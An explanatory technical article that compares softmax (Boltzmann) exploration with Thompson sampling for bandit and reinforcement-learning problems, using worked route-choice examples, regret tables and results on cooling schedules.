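# Softmax (Boltzmann) exploration compared with posterior sampling in reinforcement learning

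## The two rules and how wasted data is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns what to do by acting and observing the rewards that follow, so its own choices determine what data it gets. At every step it can exploit, taking the action that has worked best so far, or explore, trying an action whose value it does not yet know. Softmax exploration (also called Boltzmann exploration) and posterior sampling (called Thompson sampling in its simplest setting) are two standard ways of deciding. Both choose partly at random, but softmax exploration computes the odds from a point estimate, a single best guess of each action's value, while posterior sampling computes them from the posterior, the range of values the agent still considers possible, weighted by how plausible each is given the data so far.

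### Bandits and episodes

The simplest setting for both rules is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses one of K arms. Each pull pays a random reward from that arm's distribution, which is fixed and unknown to the player, and no pull affects any later one. In a simplified version of an example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), a commuter can drive to work by any of several routes. Each morning she picks one and arrives either on time (reward 1) or late (reward 0). Route k gets her there on time with probability θ_k, and she learns about a route only by driving it.

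If the driver chooses a road at every junction instead of a whole route before she leaves, her problem is an episodic decision process. The state s is the junction where she is, and the action a is the road she takes. Each drive is one episode and lasts H decisions, where H is the horizon. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes road a at junction s and then follows a given policy, which is a rule for choosing a road at every later junction. If she knew these values for the best possible policy, she would take the road with the largest Q each time. A bandit is the special case with one state and H = 1.

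Exploration is harder when a task has many steps. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that each action in such a task affects what the agent can learn later as well as what it learns now. For example, a commuter who never turns left at the first junction learns nothing about the roads that turn leads to.

### Softmax exploration

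Write μ̂_i for the average reward from arm i so far. Softmax exploration plays arm i with probability

P(i) = exp(μ̂_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(μ̂_j / τ),

where τ > 0 is the temperature. Many papers use the inverse temperature η = 1/τ instead. In an episodic problem the estimate of Q(s, a) takes the place of μ̂_i.

Suppose the commuter has two routes, with estimates of 0.8 and 0.6, and sets τ = 0.1. The exponents are 8 and 6, so she takes the better route e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the other, or on about 88% of mornings. *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Kuleshov and Precup, 2014) describes the rule as purely greedy at τ = 0, where it always plays the arm with the highest estimate, and uniformly random as τ tends to infinity. Epsilon-greedy exploration is cruder. It plays the arm with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks any arm uniformly at random, so the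 second-best arm gets the same share of trials as the worst, whereas softmax exploration favours the second-best.

The formula descends from a theory of human choice. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is on the menu. That condition alone allows many formulas. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gets to the exponential by strengthening it: the odds of a over b may depend only on the difference between their values. Call those odds ψ(d) when a is better by d. With three actions, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so

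ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

If better actions must also get higher probability, the only solutions are ψ(d) = exp(ηd) with η > 0. This is an argument for using softmax to choose between options whose values are given. It has no bearing on how an agent should learn those values, because it doesn't take into account how much data each estimate is based on.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between values, so adding a constant to every value doesn't change them. The lecture slides *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* illustrate this by adding 1,000 to every input of the same function. Multiplying the values does change the probabilities. If the commuter scores an on-time arrival as 10 points instead of 1, her estimates become 8 and 6, the exponents differ by 20, and at the same τ = 0.1 she takes the worse route about one morning in 485 million. She has in effect stopped exploring,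 even though the roads and her evidence are the same. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right temperature is "vacuous without fixing the reward scale".

### Thompson's rule

William R. Thompson proposed the other rule in 1933 as a way to divide patients between two treatments in a clinical trial. Researchers mostly ignored it for decades, though several rediscovered it independently. For yes/no rewards, it works as follows.

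1. For each arm, count the successes s and failures f so far. The posterior for that arm's success probability is the distribution Beta(s + 1, f + 1).
2. Draw one number at random from each arm's posterior.
3. Play the arm with the largest draw.
4. Observe the reward, add one to that arm's s or f, and repeat.

The Beta distribution is a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Here its density is proportional to θ^s (1 − θ)^f and its mean is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). It narrows as trials accumulate. With no data it is the flat Beta(1, 1), which *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) calls the natural starting point because it treats every success probability as equally likely. The draw in step 2 is a plausible success *probability*, not a simulated success or failure, which is a common misreading that Russo and colleagues warn against.

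Suppose the commuter has arrived on time on 3 of 4 mornings by route A and has never tried route B. The posterior for A is Beta(4, 2), with mean 2/3, and the posterior for B is flat. B's draw beats A's with probability 1/3, so that is the probability that she tries B the next morning. If B makes her late the first time, the probability falls to 1/7, and after a second late arrival it falls to 1/14. If the first attempt gets her there on time instead, it rises to 11/21. She has no temperature to set, and scoring an on-time arrival as 10 points would not change these probabilities, because the units do not affect how likely each route is to be the better one.

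These fractions are also the probabilities, given her data and the flat prior, that B is the better route. The rule always has this property, because the draws come from the posterior, which describes what the unknown true success probabilities might be. So the probability that B's draw is the largest equals the posterior probability that B's true success probability is the largest. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) defines the algorithm by this property, which it calls probability matching: at each round, the chance of playing an arm equals the posterior probability that it is optimal. The agent never has to calculate that probability, because one draw per arm is enough to make the choice.

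Probability matching breaks Luce's condition, as an example from Pitis shows. Suppose arm a is worth 2 or 5 and arm b is worth 0 or 4, each with equal probability. Arm a is best in three of the four equally likely cases, so Thompson's rule plays a over b at odds of 3 to 1. Now add an arm c known to be worth exactly 3. When a is worth 2 and b is worth 0, c is now best instead of a, so the odds of a over b drop to 2 to 1. This is a defect for someone modelling consistent tastes, but I think an agent looking for the best arm is right to compare a and b with c as well as with each other, because a no longer gains from beating b when a is worth less than 3.

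The same idea extends to episodic problems. The agent draws one model of the whole environment from its posterior and acts optimally for that model throughout an episode.

### Regret

The usual measure of what exploration costs is regret, the reward an agent loses compared with always acting optimally. In a bandit, let the gap Δ_i be the difference in mean reward between the best arm and arm i, and let N_i be the number of times the agent plays arm i in T rounds. Then

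Regret(T) = Σ_i Δ_i · E[N_i].

If the commuter's two routes have true on-time rates of 80% and 60%, the gap is 0.2, and 50 mornings on the worse route mean ten fewer on-time arrivals on average. Regret calculated this way is a count of the trials that used a worse option, each weighted by how much worse that option was. It depends on the true rates, so whether she happened to arrive on time on a particular morning does not change it.

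Regret on a single problem can be misleading, since a rule may happen to suit that problem. Bayes regret averages over many problems drawn from a prior distribution. Russo and colleagues simulated three-armed bandits both ways, once with success probabilities fixed at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and once with new probabilities drawn uniformly for each of ten thousand runs. Regret per round was generally lower at first and higher later on the fixed problem than on the random ones. The fixed probabilities are closer together than three random ones usually are, so early mistakes add less regret, but the agent takes longer to tell the arms apart.

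Over a long run, how regret grows with the number of rounds matters most. Suppose the commuter's estimates of 0.8 and 0.6 are exactly right. With softmax exploration at τ = 0.1, she still takes the worse route on 12% of mornings, and will continue to do so unless she lowers the temperature. She therefore loses about 24 on-time arrivals every 1,000 rounds. The table compares this with two hypothetical rules that have also lost 24 by round 1,000 but whose regret grows more slowly.

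| Growth of regret | After 1,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (proportional to T) | 24 | about 23,800 |
| Square-root (proportional to √T) | 24 | about 750 |
| Logarithmic (proportional to log T) | 24 | about 48 |

Linear growth means that the agent's mistakes never become rarer. The lecture notes *Multi-armed bandits and beyond* say that a strategy is not learning anything if the proportion of pulls going to inferior arms does not change with time. The commuter's estimates may well be improving even though her behaviour isn't. With square-root growth, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. With logarithmic growth, the next 999,000 rounds add only as much loss as the first 1,000 did.

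Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no rule that does well across all such bandits can improve on logarithmic growth. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) states the bound as a sum over the inferior arms of terms of order σ² log T / Δ_i, where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The bound therefore grows as the arms get closer. Ignoring logarithms, telling two arms apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² plays, each losing Δ, for a total loss of about 1/Δ. But an agent that never tells them apart loses at most ΔT. The two losses are equal at Δ = 1/√T, where each is about √T. Over a million rounds, the gap that causes the largest loss is therefore around 0.001, and that loss is about 1,000. A logarithmic guarantee describes one fixed problem over a long run, while a square-root guarantee holds for whatever gap turns out to be worst. The guarantees for softmax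 exploration depend on how τ changes over time, which a later section covers.

### Directed and undirected exploration

Regret measures the waste but doesn't identify its cause. *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning*, a 1992 technical report by Sebastian Thrun, drew a distinction that the field still uses to explain it. In undirected exploration, the agent chooses actions at random, without considering what it does not know. In directed exploration, it uses a record of the learning process, such as how often it has tried an action or how uncertain its estimate is, to decide what to try next.

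Amin and colleagues class softmax exploration as undirected and posterior sampling as directed. Softmax exploration does favour arms that look good, but it gives two arms with the same average the same probability, even if one average comes from a thousand trials and the other from two. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* makes the same criticism of both epsilon-greedy and softmax. Neither method accounts for epistemic uncertainty, the part of the agent's uncertainty that more data would remove. Posterior sampling is also random, but its randomness comes from that uncertainty and shrinks as data reduce it.

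An early experiment with a simulated robot shows how much directing exploration can matter. In *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, Thrun and Moller had the robot learn to get around an obstacle by either of two equally good paths. When it chose actions uniformly at random, it crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs, and the controller it learned found neither path. A directed version sought out regions where it expected its model to be inaccurate and backed off when a collision looked likely. It crashed in 4,000 of 15,000 runs and found both paths. Neither version is one of the two rules compared here. Choosing actions uniformly at random is softmax exploration at infinite temperature, its least favourable setting, so the result supports Thrun's distinction but doesn't show how a sensibly tuned softmax would have done.

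How much wasted data matters depends on the consequences of a wasted trial. In a simulator, a wasted trial uses a little computing time, so a rule that needs ten times the data may still be the practical choice. Outside a simulator, trials often involve people. Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* lists news recommendation, dynamic pricing and ad placement among the ways large technology companies already use bandit methods. In these applications, a wasted trial means that a customer sees the wrong price or a dull headline. In medicine, it means that a patient gets the worse treatment. Kuleshov and Precup used data from a 2001–2002 trial of opioid addiction treatments to simulate assigning patients with bandit algorithms, and found that at least 50% more of them would have been treated successfully. This finding supports adapting to results as they arrive, but not posterior sampling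 in particular, because Thompson's rule was not among the six algorithms they tested. In their separate benchmark experiments, simple heuristics, including softmax exploration, beat rules with stronger theoretical guarantees in most settings.

When the data are human ratings of a language model's answers, the number of ratings a method needs to reach a given quality is a more natural measure of waste than regret. A rater loses little by comparing two poor answers, so regret in the strict sense may be small. But the rater's time is scarce, and a comparison whose outcome the developers could have predicted takes as much of it as an informative one.

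## Three arms with unequal data: what each rule does next

Suppose a delivery company can send each van by one of three routes, which are the three arms of a bandit. The reward is 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one. Vans on arm A have been on time in 600 of 1,000 deliveries, an average reward of 0.6. Vans on arm B have been on time in 500 of 1,000, an average of 0.5. Arm C also averages 0.5, but the company has tried it only twice, with one van on time and one late.

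### The next delivery

With softmax exploration at τ = 0.1, the exponents are 6, 5 and 5. Dividing every term by e⁵ leaves weights of e, 1 and 1, which add up to 4.718, so

P(A) = 2.718 / 4.718 ≈ 57.6%, and P(B) = P(C) = 1 / 4.718 ≈ 21.2%.

For Thompson sampling with flat priors, the posteriors are Beta(601, 401) for A, Beta(501, 501) for B and Beta(2, 2) for C. A's posterior has a standard deviation of only 0.015, so its draw will be close to 0.6. The density of Beta(2, 2) is 6θ(1 − θ), which gives C's draw the following chance of exceeding 0.6:

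P(θ_C > 0.6) = 1 − (3 × 0.6² − 2 × 0.6³) = 1 − 0.648 = 0.352.

Allowing for the spread in A's draw changes the answer by less than 0.001. B's draw is on average 0.1 below A's, and the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 0.022, so B's draw exceeds A's only when the difference is about 4.5 standard deviations from its average. That happens three or four times in a million. B's draw must also exceed C's, which reduces the probability to about two in a million. Thompson sampling therefore plays A about 65% of the time, C about 35% and B almost never.

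Softmax exploration chooses B and C with equal probability at every temperature τ, because the ratio of their probabilities is exp((0.5 − 0.5)/τ) = 1. A lower temperature therefore saves deliveries on B only by postponing the first trial of C, as the table shows. The table's last two columns assume that the true rates of A and B equal their averages and that the shares stay fixed until C is tried.

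| Rule | A | B | C | On-time deliveries lost on B per 1,000 rounds | Average wait for a trial of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, τ = 0.02 | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7 | 150 rounds |
| Softmax, τ = 0.05 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 11 | 9 rounds |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% | 21 | 5 rounds |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 35.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32 | 3 rounds |
| Thompson sampling | 64.8% | 0.0002% | 35.2% | 0.0002 | 3 rounds |

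Even at infinite temperature, C's share would be only a third, slightly less than Thompson sampling gives it.

Softmax exploration can do worse when the arms' averages differ. Russo and colleagues use a similar example, in which the three arms have 600 successes in 1,000 tries, 400 in 1,000 and 1 in 3. Thompson sampling plays them about 82%, 0% and 18% of the time. Softmax exploration at τ = 0.1, applied to the raw averages, would play the second arm 11% of the time and the third 6%. It would therefore play the second arm about twice as often as the third, even though 1,000 tries have shown the second to be worse than the first and the third has been tried only three times.

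### What the trials of B buy

At τ = 0.1, softmax exploration plays B about 212 times in 1,000 rounds. Each play loses 0.1 on-time deliveries on average, for a total of about 21. These plays give the company almost no usable information to justify this regret. Even if all 212 vans arrived on time, B's average would rise only to 712/1,212, or 0.587, which is still below 0.6.

Learning C's true rate would help the company far more than learning B's. Suppose the company could learn C's true rate for free, with 1,000 deliveries still to make. There is a 35% chance that C is better than A, and in those cases its rate is higher by about 0.145 on average. The company could then switch to C, so knowing C's rate would gain it 0.352 × 0.145 × 1,000, or about 51 on-time deliveries on average. Knowing B's rate would gain it less than a ten-thousandth of a delivery, because B is very unlikely to be better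 than A and could be better only by a tiny margin.

### Two separate faults

The example shows two faults in softmax exploration. The first is that it keeps trying arm B, even though B's estimate is poor and the agent has very little uncertainty about it. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) makes this criticism of undirected exploration in general, arguing that an action with a poor estimate is worth trying only if that estimate is uncertain enough.

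The second fault is that softmax exploration doesn't favour an arm the agent knows little about. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar, 2018) illustrates both faults with two diagrams of six actions. In one, softmax exploration keeps choosing at random after the agent has identified the best action. In the other, it gives the fifth and sixth actions nearly the same probability, although the sixth action's value is far more uncertain. The diagrams don't measure how much either fault hurts performance, and the paper's Atari experiments used an epsilon-greedy agent as the comparison.

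Fixing one fault would leave the other in place. If the company dropped B and applied softmax to A and C alone, it would fix the first fault and raise C's share to 27%. But C would get the same 27% if its record were 500 successes in 1,000 tries. The company could instead add a bonus to the estimate of any arm with little data, an approach a later section covers. That would raise C's share, but B would still get a share unless the company also lowered the temperature.

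Varying the amount of data on C while keeping its average at 0.5 isolates the second fault. Softmax exploration plays C 21% of the time, however many times C has been tried. Thompson sampling plays C 35% of the time after 2 tries, about 18% after 20, about 3% after 100, and a few times in a million after 1,000. By then C is in the same position as B, and Thompson sampling almost never plays either.

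The first fault gets worse when more arms are known to be inferior. If the company had ten routes with B's record instead of one, softmax exploration at τ = 0.1 would send 73% of vans down those ten routes, losing about 73 on-time deliveries per 1,000. C's share would fall to 7%. Thompson sampling would still send fewer than one van in 10,000 down the ten routes combined. A lower temperature would reduce softmax's loss, but C's share would fall further.

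### Five more results from C

If C's next five vans are all late, its on-time record becomes 1 in 7. Its softmax exponent falls from 5 to 1.43, and its Thompson sampling posterior becomes Beta(2, 7), whose draws exceed 0.6 with probability of about 0.009. If all five are on time, its record becomes 6 in 7, its exponent rises to 8.57, and its posterior becomes Beta(7, 2), whose draws exceed 0.6 with probability of about 0.89. The table gives the new shares, with A's and B's records unchanged.

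| C's record | Softmax: A | Softmax: B | Softmax: C | Thompson: A | Thompson: B | Thompson: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% | 64.8% | almost 0 | 35.2% |
| 1 in 7 | 72.6% | 26.7% | 0.8% | 99.1% | almost 0 | 0.9% |
| 6 in 7 | 6.9% | 2.5% | 90.5% | 10.7% | almost 0 | 89.3% |

The two rules now nearly agree about C, because five failures in a row lowered its average a lot and softmax exploration responds to averages. The main difference is now in B, whose share under softmax rises from 21% to 27%. The company has learned nothing new about B, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so part of the share C loses goes to B. Thompson sampling moves nearly all of C's share to A. It also still plays C thousands of times as often as B, even though C's average is now 0.14 and B's is 0.5. After only seven tries, there is still some chance that C is better than A, while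 after 1,000 tries there is almost none that B is.

The rules differ more in how they reach those five results. After one failure, C's average drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and its share under softmax exploration drops from 21% to 5%. Its share under Thompson sampling drops only from 35% to 18%, because one late van is weak evidence. If C were an excellent route that happened to start with a late delivery, the average wait for its next trial would be about 21 rounds with softmax exploration and under 6 with Thompson sampling.

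If C keeps failing, both rules try it less and less often. On average, softmax exploration needs about 250 rounds to collect the five failures, and Thompson sampling needs just under 100. During its 250 rounds, softmax exploration also sends about 67 vans by route B, even though the company has already answered its question about that route. That is about 13 deliveries by B for each one that provides information about C.

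After five successes, the difference between the two rules appears later. Suppose C keeps succeeding at the same rate until its record is 60 in 70. Its average is still 0.857, so at the same temperature softmax exploration still sends more than 9% of vans by the two worse routes, losing about 27 on-time deliveries per 1,000. By then, Thompson sampling would choose A less than once in 10,000 rounds. The company could lower τ as it gathers data, but every arm would still share the same temperature, however much data each one has.

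### What the chance of being best leaves out

Thompson sampling is also limited because it picks each arm with the probability that the arm is best, regardless of how much the company would learn from a trial or whether it has time to use what it learns. If the company has only one delivery left, it can't use anything it learns from that delivery, so it should pick A, which has the highest expected rate. Thompson sampling still picks C 35% of the time, just as it would with 1,000 deliveries left.

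In *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025) measured the effect of this lack of planning by simulating a bandit with two arms. One arm was known to have a mean reward of 0, and the other's mean was drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0. They compared Thompson sampling with a policy computed by dynamic programming, which accounts for how each trial would change later beliefs. Over 20,000 runs, the planned policy had substantially lower regret, so Thompson sampling is some way from optimal even with two arms.

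For a bandit like the delivery example, there is a limit to how bad this can get. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes on average as any other policy, where a mistake is a round spent on any arm but the best. The proof, which came from an early version of the language model GPT-5.6, requires the arms to be independent, so playing one reveals nothing about the others.

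A single remaining round shows where the factor of two comes from. If one arm is best with probability 1 − ε and another with probability ε, always choosing the first gives a mistake with probability ε. Thompson sampling chooses the wrong arm with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so the ratio approaches 2 as ε shrinks. For the company's last delivery, the chance of a mistake is 46% with Thompson sampling and 35% when choosing A, a ratio of 1.3. The theorem's bound on mistakes does not carry over to regret, because a mistake that loses 0.3 counts the same as one that loses 0.001.

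Without independence, the limitation can slow learning much more. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, describe a problem with K ordinary arms, where arm θ gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An extra arm always gives 1/(2θ). After one play of the extra arm, the agent knows which ordinary arm to choose. But Thompson sampling never plays the extra arm, because its reward is never more than 1/2 and so it cannot be the best. Instead, it tries the ordinary arms one at a time, and with K = 100 it needs about 50 tries on average to find the best one.

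Russo and Van Roy's alternative, information-directed sampling, chooses actions to minimise the squared expected loss divided by the information gained about which action is best. It plays the extra arm first and the best arm from then on. In their simulations it also beat Thompson sampling on ordinary bandits with independent arms. Russo and colleagues caution, however, that its heavier computation may make it impractical for some problems where Thompson sampling works well. Softmax exploration would play the extra arm occasionally, since it never rules any arm out, but the frequency would depend only on the arm's estimated reward, not on the information gained by playing it.

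## A certain payoff against an uncertain better arm: why cooling schedules fail

At a fixed temperature, softmax exploration never stops choosing arms the agent knows are worse. The usual remedy is a cooling schedule, which lowers τ (and so raises η = 1/τ) over time. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues constructed a two-armed bandit on which such schedules fail. One arm always pays 1/2. The other pays 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and 0 otherwise, so it is better by Δ on average, but a single unlucky try makes it look much worse.

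The examples below use Δ = 0.1, so the better arm gives a reward 60% of the time. An agent that played the certain arm for a million rounds would lose 100,000 in reward.

### Cooling too slowly

Suppose the agent already has both averages exactly right, so that exploring can teach it nothing. Softmax exploration still picks the worse arm with probability

P(worse) = 1 / (1 + exp(ηΔ)).

For regret to grow only logarithmically, this probability must fall about as fast as 1/(Δ²t), because the sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T, so η must be about log(tΔ²)/Δ. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that if η grows more slowly than this, regret grows faster than log T/Δ, even with perfect estimates.

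With η = log t and Δ = 0.1, exp(ηΔ) is t^0.1, which is only about 4 at round 1,000,000. By then the agent still picks the worse arm 20% of the time and has lost about 21,800 in reward. That share would not fall to 1% until about round 9 × 10¹⁹. An agent that chose at random for the first 100 rounds and then set η = 10 log(0.01t), the rate Proposition 1 calls for, would have lost about 90 by round 1,000,000.

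### Cooling too fast

Real agents don't start with perfect estimates. Suppose the agent tries each arm once in the first two rounds and then uses softmax exploration with η = 3 log t. With probability 0.4, the better arm pays 0 on its first try. Its average is then 0 against the certain arm's 1/2, so the agent tries it again at round t with probability

1 / (1 + exp(η/2)) = 1 / (1 + t^1.5).

The agent's chance of trying the better arm is 16% at round 3, 3% at round 10 and 0.003% at round 1,000. It gets no new data on that arm unless it plays it, and the certain arm's average stays at 1/2 however often the agent plays it. The probability that the agent never tries the better arm again is about 0.29, the product of its chances of not trying it at round 3, round 4 and so on. About 12% of all runs (0.4 × 0.29) therefore stay on the worse arm forever. Averaged over all runs, these runs alone add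 about 11,800 to regret every million rounds, so regret grows linearly.

Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper states that regret on this kind of problem is linear if η exceeds 2 log t from the start, though strictly the proof needs η ≥ c log t for some c greater than 2. The threshold is 2 because, with η = c log t, the chance of trying the uncertain arm again falls as t^(−c/2). When c is above 2, the sum of these chances is finite, so with some probability the agent never tries the arm again. When c is 2 or less, the sum is infinite and the agent is certain to try it again eventually.

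Proposition 1 therefore requires η to grow like log t/Δ, while Theorem 1 rules out anything above 2 log t. When Δ is below 1/2, log t/Δ exceeds 2 log t, so no schedule of the form c log t can meet both conditions. The table shows the trade-off at Δ = 0.1. The second and third columns assume perfect estimates, and the last two count only runs in which the better arm fails on its first try and is never tried again.

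| Schedule | Worse arm's share at round 1,000,000 | Reward lost by then | Chance of no second try after a failure | Runs locked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = log t | 20% | 21,800 | 0 | 0 |
| η = 2 log t | 6% | 7,300 | 0 | 0 |
| η = 3 log t | 1.6% | 2,200 | 29% | 12% |
| η = 10 log t | 0.0001% | about 1 | 99.4% | 40% |

The fastest schedule in the table that avoids permanent lock-in, η = 2 log t, still sends 6% of plays to the worse arm after a million rounds.

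Starting with a low η and raising it quickly later doesn't help if the agent sets the schedule without knowing how long the run will last. The better arm could fail on every try before the rapid cooling begins. A long losing streak is less likely than a single failure, but its probability doesn't shrink as the run gets longer, so the loss still grows linearly over a long enough run.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues say their result covers any monotone schedule, meaning one in which η never falls. That is slightly too strong, because the schedule they recommend is also monotone but avoids the problem by using the length of the run to decide when to cool. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) describes the finding as linear regret for any monotone schedule, but with η = log t the regret under perfect estimates grows roughly as T^0.9, which is bad but not linear. The finding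 also concerns problems with few arms. A later section covers problems with hundreds of arms, where ignoring uncertainty can add little regret.

### Thompson sampling after the same failure

Suppose an agent using Thompson sampling knows that the certain arm pays 1/2 and starts with a flat prior on the other arm. After one failure, the posterior for the better arm's success probability is Beta(1, 2), and a draw from it exceeds 1/2 with probability 1/4. The agent therefore has a 1/4 chance of trying the arm again in each round. The average wait is four rounds, and the chance of waiting more than 20 is about 0.3%. Unlike softmax's probability, the 1/4 doesn't shrink during the wait, because the agent learns nothing new about the arm.

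The probability falls only when the arm fails again. After n failures and no successes it is 1/2^(n+1), so the average wait is 2^(n+1) rounds. Long waits are expensive, but the losing streaks that cause them are rare. The better arm fails its first n tries with probability (1/2 − Δ)^n, so the total expected loss from waiting after such streaks is at most

Σ Δ · (1/2 − Δ)^n · 2^(n+1) = 2Δ · Σ (1 − 2Δ)^n = 1 − 2Δ,

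where both sums start at n = 1. At Δ = 0.1 the agent loses at most 0.8 in reward over the whole run, against 11,800 per million rounds for softmax exploration with η = 3 log t. The total stays below 1 however small the gap is, because each wait matches the strength of the evidence against the arm. This calculation covers only opening streaks. An arm can also have bad luck after a success, but by then it takes more failures to pull the posterior down.

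### Exploring first and then committing

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives a schedule that does achieve logarithmic regret. For K arms, rewards between 0 and 1 and a run of T rounds, it sets

η = 1 for t < τ₀, and η = log(tΔ²)/Δ afterwards, where τ₀ = 16eK log T / Δ².

With two arms, Δ = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000, the first phase lasts about 120,000 rounds. At η = 1 the agent chooses almost at random, playing the better arm 52.5% of the time, and loses about 5,700. Then η jumps to about 71, and the worse arm's share drops below 0.1%. The remaining 880,000 rounds add only about 20 to the loss. The softmax formula has very little effect in either phase. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that the schedule is essentially an explore-then-commit strategy, in which the agent tries every arm for a set period and then settles on the best one.

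The first phase is also much longer than it needs to be. By its end, the agent has played each arm more than 57,000 times, and the gap is about 50 times the standard error of the better arm's average. The theorem's bound on regret is about 122,000 here, more than the 100,000 the agent could lose by never playing the better arm. The bound also grows as 1/Δ² when the gap shrinks, while the best rules achieve regret that grows as 1/Δ.

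A more serious problem is that the agent must know in advance the gap Δ between the arms, which is part of what it is trying to learn. If the agent set the schedule for a gap of 0.1 and the true gap were 0.01, it would still have a 28% chance of playing the worse arm at round 1,000,000. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call the schedule "admittedly artificial" and conclude that standard softmax exploration is no more effective than epsilon-greedy for minimising regret. Their fix, which the next section covers, gives each arm a separate temperature that depends on how often the agent has tried it.

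They also tested softmax exploration on a problem with ten arms, a gap of 0.01 and a million rounds, with η constant, growing as log t or growing as √t. Some versions did reasonably well when their parameters happened to suit the problem. When they set the first 5,000 rewards from the best arm to 0, every version failed to identify that arm as the best. Their repaired rule still did well, as did UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each arm's estimate, with larger bonuses for arms the agent has tried less often.

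This test assumes something much worse than ordinary bad luck. An arm that pays out 51% of the time has less than a one in 10^1,500 chance of failing 5,000 times in a row. The calculation with a single failure is better evidence of how often lock-in would happen in practice.

*Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (Gupta, Kong and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that requires no knowledge of the gap. It alternates short phases, in which the agent plays every arm a set number of times, with softmax phases that each last twice as long as the one before. The forced plays let an agent that has locked in to the wrong arm recover. Regret grows as K(log T)^(1+a), where a is any positive number the user chooses.

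The constants in that guarantee are enormous, however. With a = 1, a gap of 0.1 and one extra forced play per arm in each successive phase, the bound includes a factor of about 2^4,400. The experiments are more informative. On several real datasets, the method matched or beat the leading alternatives with very little forced exploration.

### Schedules that guarantee convergence

Long before the 2017 paper, researchers had cooling schedules with a different guarantee. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, defined a class of rules they called "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". A rule belongs to this class if it meets two conditions:

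- The agent tries every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
- In the limit, the agent always chooses the action with the highest estimated value.

They proved that, under such a rule and some technical conditions, a standard learning method's estimates of Q(s, a) converge to the correct values and the agent's behaviour becomes optimal. Softmax exploration is such a rule if η in each state grows as the logarithm of the number of visits, divided by a factor that the agent recalculates as it learns. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues explain that, in a bandit, this schedule keeps every arm's probability at 1/t or more at round t. Since the sum of 1/t is infinite, the agent never permanently stops pulling any arm.

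But convergence can be extremely slow. A probability of 1/t guarantees an arm only about 14 tries on average in the first million rounds. If the better arm starts badly and gets only these guaranteed tries, it has had about log t of them by round t. For an arm that pays out 60% of the time, the chance that its average is still below 1/2 after n tries falls roughly as exp(−0.02n). With n = log t, that is t^(−0.02), so regret grows roughly as T^0.98. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note more generally that regret under this schedule is always less than linear, but can be arbitrarily close to linear on some problems.

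This is a worst-case argument. In a published review of the paper by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, a reviewer asked whether the 2000 schedule would lose much on problems of practical size. The paper's experiments didn't include that schedule.

*Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) analyses a logarithmic schedule in problems with many states, setting η to a constant b times the logarithm of the number of steps. In the two-armed problem, b would play the same role as c, so a small value would waste plays on the worse arm and a value above 2 would risk lock-in.

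### What is proved about Thompson sampling

Lai and Robbins's lower bound gives a standard for judging these losses. Suppose the worse arm pays 1 half the time, instead of paying 1/2 every time, and the better arm still pays 1 with probability 60%. Over a large number of rounds T, any rule that does well on all such problems must play the worse arm at least about (log T)/D times. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the 50% arm from the 60% arm, which measures how quickly results from the first would rule out the second. Here D is about 0.0204, so a million rounds require about 677 plays of the worse arm. Each loses 0.1 on average, for an unavoidable loss of about 68.

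The Lai–Robbins bound doesn't apply to a rule tuned to one gap. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) gives a two-armed example in which a rule tuned to Δ has regret of about log T/(2Δ), a quarter of the Lai–Robbins limit for the same noise. This doesn't contradict the bound, because that rule would do badly on problems with a smaller gap. Theorem 2's schedule also requires knowing Δ, so its logarithmic regret is a weaker result than logarithmic regret achieved without that knowledge.

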